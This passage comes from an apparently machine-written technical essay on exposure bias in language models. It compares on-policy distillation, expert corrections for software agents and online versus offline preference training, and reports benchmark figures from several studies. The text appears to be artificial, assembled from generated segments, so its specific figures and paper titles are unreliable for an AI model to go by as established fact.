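$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\bar D(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\bar D(x)\big], \qquad \bar D(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

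With forward KL, this is ordinary distillation when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda = 1$, it is the regret that Arora and colleagues defined, divided by the length and with the teacher replacing the source of real text. The update treats the student's text as fixed, so it doesn't directly reward the student for producing prefixes where prediction is easy.

In the two-letter language from the first section, on-policy training would include ten times as many prefixes that begin with b, where the model predicts badly. Once the model has learned the right frequency for b, the two kinds of training use the same prefixes. Both have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, so on-policy training should help most when the student is too small to do so or has little data.

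Agarwal and colleagues distilled a 3-billion-parameter T5 model into students with 77 to 800 million parameters. In summarisation, training wholly or partly on text the student generated beat training on the fixed data across student sizes and divergences. In translation, training only on the student's text worked best. On school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose with the share of student text once that share reached 25%. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

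The best divergence depended on the task. With greedy decoding, summaries were about equally good under any of the divergences, but with plain sampling, reverse KL and similar divergences produced better, less varied summaries. In translation, divergences intermediate between forward and reverse KL worked best, and the differences were smaller for the larger student. This fits the earlier point that the direction of the KL matters mainly when a model can't match its target. In general instruction following, reverse KL did much better than forward KL.

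These are among the best experiments on exposure bias, because they change the prefixes while keeping the teacher's feedback and the divergence the same. However, the fixed dataset for arithmetic held about 5,300 worked solutions, whereas the student generated new ones throughout training. In summarisation, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, with no human summaries, beat ordinary distillation on all the articles. The student's text may have helped partly because it was new and varied. Ruling this out would require the teacher to generate equally many fresh texts, which takes more computation because the teacher is the larger model.

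### What the teacher's feedback contributes

Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to teach mathematical reasoning. The student writes a solution, and the teacher computes the probability of each token the student chose. The reward for a token is

$$\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which averages to minus the reverse KL at that position. A token that the teacher finds much less likely than the student does gets a large penalty.

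The lab began with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on 400,000 recorded solutions. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. By extrapolation, the lab estimated that reaching 70% with recorded solutions would take about 2 million of them and 9 to 30 times as much computation. Qwen's developers had earlier reported a similar advantage over reinforcement learning:

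| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The lab's comparison with recorded solutions doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes, because QwQ-32B wrote the recorded solutions while Qwen3-8B graded the student's, and the direction of the KL divergence also changed.

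Another of the lab's experiments isolates the effect of more detailed feedback. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. In both stages, the model being trained generated its own text, so only the feedback differed. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10. The reward indicates only whether a whole solution is right, while the teacher scores every token. Much of the speed of on-policy distillation therefore comes from detailed feedback. But the teacher existed only because reinforcement learning had already found a good way to solve the problems.

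#### Avoiding mistakes or recovering from them

The lab argues that a student must learn to recover from its own mistakes, but its worked example shows the student learning to avoid a mistake. A question asks how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalises the words that begin this wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable given everything before it. The student learns to recover only if the teacher would have recovered from the same prefix.

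A benchmark score can't distinguish these two effects. The earlier model, which makes a first mistake with probability 0.01 per token and another with probability 0.9 after each mistake, averages 8.4 wrong tokens in 100. Halving the chance of a first mistake lowers the average to 4.4. Halving the typical length of a run of mistakes, from ten tokens to five, lowers it to 4.6. On-policy training could produce either improvement, but only the second would mean that the model recovers better from its mistakes.

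### Hard labels, soft labels and prefixes

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, discussed earlier, reports that a mixture of hard and soft labels reduces exposure bias even on the teacher's prefixes. Its additional experiments cross the two remedies, so we can compare changing the prefixes with changing the labels. These are average benchmark scores:

| Teacher and student | Teacher's prefixes, soft labels | Teacher's prefixes, mixed labels | Student's prefixes, soft labels | Student's prefixes, mixed labels |
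|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | 23.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 1.5B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 50.2 |

With soft labels throughout, changing the prefixes raised scores by 2.5 to 4.1 points, more than changing the labels did in all three pairs. In a fourth pair, Qwen2.5 from 7 to 3 billion parameters, mixed labels scored higher, at 53.5 to 52.8. This was the only one of the four pairs in which the method from *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* did better than on-policy distillation, although the paper's abstract presents it as the better method. The on-policy runs also seem to have used the student's text for only about three batches in ten. Their main drawback was speed, at 148 seconds per step compared with 15 for mixed labels.

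Combining the two remedies gains less than the sum of their separate gains. For the Llama pair, mixed labels alone gained 3.0 points and student prefixes alone gained 4.1, but together they gained only 4.5. The two remedies may partly solve the same problem, although a small student could also be near its limit.

Small artificial tasks suggest that the better kind of label depends on how much damage a wrong token does. At the 20% of positions where a wrong token did the most damage, hard labels gave less weighted error than soft labels (0.10 compared with 0.30 in the dialogue task). At the safest 20%, soft labels did better (0.005 compared with 0.015). Overall exposure bias in that task was 0.17 with soft labels, 0.06 with hard labels and 0.05 with a mixture. A hard label trains the student to favour a single token, which is useful when the alternatives would do serious damage.

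Some of the benefit may have little to do with dangerous positions. Entropy regularisation, applied equally at all positions, raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student's average from 51.9 to 54.5, most of the way to the best mixed method's 55.2. The regularised student never trained on its own text, so this result supports Huszár's emphasis on the objective.

### Expert corrections for software agents

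Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to software agents, which make unusually long sequences of decisions:

1. The student starts trying to fix a bug in a codebase.
2. After a random number of turns, up to 30, a stronger model takes over without being told that another model did the earlier work.
3. The program keeps the attempt only if the final code passes the tests.
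4. The student trains on the stronger model's turns, with its own turns as the prefix.

In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. Unlike on-policy distillation, the method needs only the expert's actions, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning. It cuts the student's solution off at a random point and has the teacher finish it.

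Compared with training on complete expert attempts, training on corrections improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. In tests by Lauffer and colleagues, the best 32-billion-parameter model fixed 40.0% of the bugs, and an earlier model trained on expert attempts fixed 36.4%. The earlier model's developers had reported 40.2%, so the absolute numbers depend a good deal on the test set-up.

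The relative gains are good evidence that the prefixes matter. In both conditions, the expert chose every action that the student learned to imitate, the tests filtered the attempts, and the loss was the same. Each corrected attempt even contained fewer turns to learn from, since the student did not train on its own turns.

Training on attempts that the student completed alone made the larger student worse, even though all of those attempts passed the tests. Some contained long stretches of repeated file reading, and training reinforced this repetition. The experimenters therefore removed any attempt with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands, but the larger student still got worse. As in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with Qwen3-32B, training a model on its own text didn't help when it had no better actions to learn from.

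In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer and colleagues used a text-embedding model to measure how far the students' histories drifted from the expert's. The distance grew over the course of an attempt, by similar amounts for both sizes of student, while the distance between two sets of expert attempts stayed near zero. But they acknowledge that a student can move away from the expert without making a mistake, just by approaching the problem differently. The best results came from training on a mix of corrections and complete expert attempts.

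### Reinforcement learning without new data

Reinforcement learning sometimes beats likelihood training even when both use the same human data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in a common setting where people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. An offline method trains the generator directly on those comparisons. An online method first trains a reward model to predict them, then has the generator write new answers and trains it using the reward model's scores. The reward model is trained only on the original comparisons, so the new answers add no information about what people want.

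They prove that the two methods should give the same result if training is perfect and the reward model can express the same preferences as the generator. Let $\hat Q$ be the generator that offline training finds. The equivalent reward model scores a text by $\log \hat Q(x)$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, $H$, then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\log \hat Q(x)\big] + H(Q) = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat Q)$$

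which is highest when $Q = \hat Q$. The detour leads back to the same place.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts using online and offline methods, with the same starting point, human comparisons and optimiser for both. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data.

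Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. With limited data, the reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for what makes a summary good. Reinforcement learning then searches only among generators that do well under such a rule, while offline training searches among all generators. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the generator picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator.

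If this explanation is right, the online method's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In a test with two-word summaries, the method gained at most about one percentage point. In a second test, which replaced the preferences with a score for word overlap with a reference summary, it gained nothing.

The two-word result doesn't distinguish their explanation from exposure bias, since errors can barely accumulate in a two-word text. The word-overlap test is more useful because the summaries kept their normal length. Even so, a reward model can't estimate overlap well without the reference, and training on the model's own outputs with bad feedback would be useless under either explanation.

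Another result fits exposure bias better. When all the human-style comparisons were between summaries written by the starting model, both methods learned from that model's own text, and one round of online training from it did only about as well as offline training. A further online round, starting from the offline model, still helped, so this can't be the full explanation.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover explains the benefit, because a language model can't take back a token. This is too strong, since a reasoning model can correct a written mistake without deleting it. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, that a teacher-forced model never learns to recover. But the teacher-forced models that He and colleagues tested returned to normal after random words in the prefix, so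 this claim is too strong as well.

Their theorem also doesn't cover every use of reinforcement learning. When a program runs the model's code or checks its answer to a mathematics problem, the result is information that the training text didn't contain. That information can explain an improvement even if training on the model's own prefixes had no effect.

### Which predictions held

Bengio, Ranzato and their colleagues would expect a model to improve when it trains on its own prefixes with suitable targets, even if nothing else changes. Models did improve this way in the distillation experiments and in the work on software agents. They would also expect the benefit to grow with the length of the text. There is little evidence for this because few of these experiments varied length, and the two-word summaries made the task easier as well as the text shorter.

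On Schmidt's view, the student's text should help because it is new and varied, so fresh text from another source might help as much. On-policy distillation succeeded with 5% of the articles, which is consistent with this view. But the corrections for software agents gave the student no more expert actions than ordinary training did, so variety alone is a less convincing explanation in that case.

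Huszár's argument implies that changing the objective should help even if the prefixes stay the same, and both entropy regularisation and mixed labels did help. But the objective can't be the only cause of bad output, because using student prefixes also helped when the divergence stayed the same.

Bachmann and Nagarajan would expect training on a model's own outputs to help little on their path-star task, where the model already fails at its first choice. A teacher who names the correct node would add nothing, because the training text already contains it. A reward for reaching the goal would provide information only about whether the first choice was right, and the models in the earlier experiments had at least that much information and still failed to learn the task. None of the on-policy experiments above tested this expectation.

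Foster and colleagues proved that a learner that can consult the expert has no general advantage on long sequences if it can represent the expert. Most of the students here were much smaller than their teachers, so the gains don't contradict the theorem. The fairest test would use a student and teacher of the same size. Thinking Machines Lab used such a pair in its reinforcement-learning experiment, but compared on-policy distillation only with reinforcement learning, not with distillation on the teacher's text.
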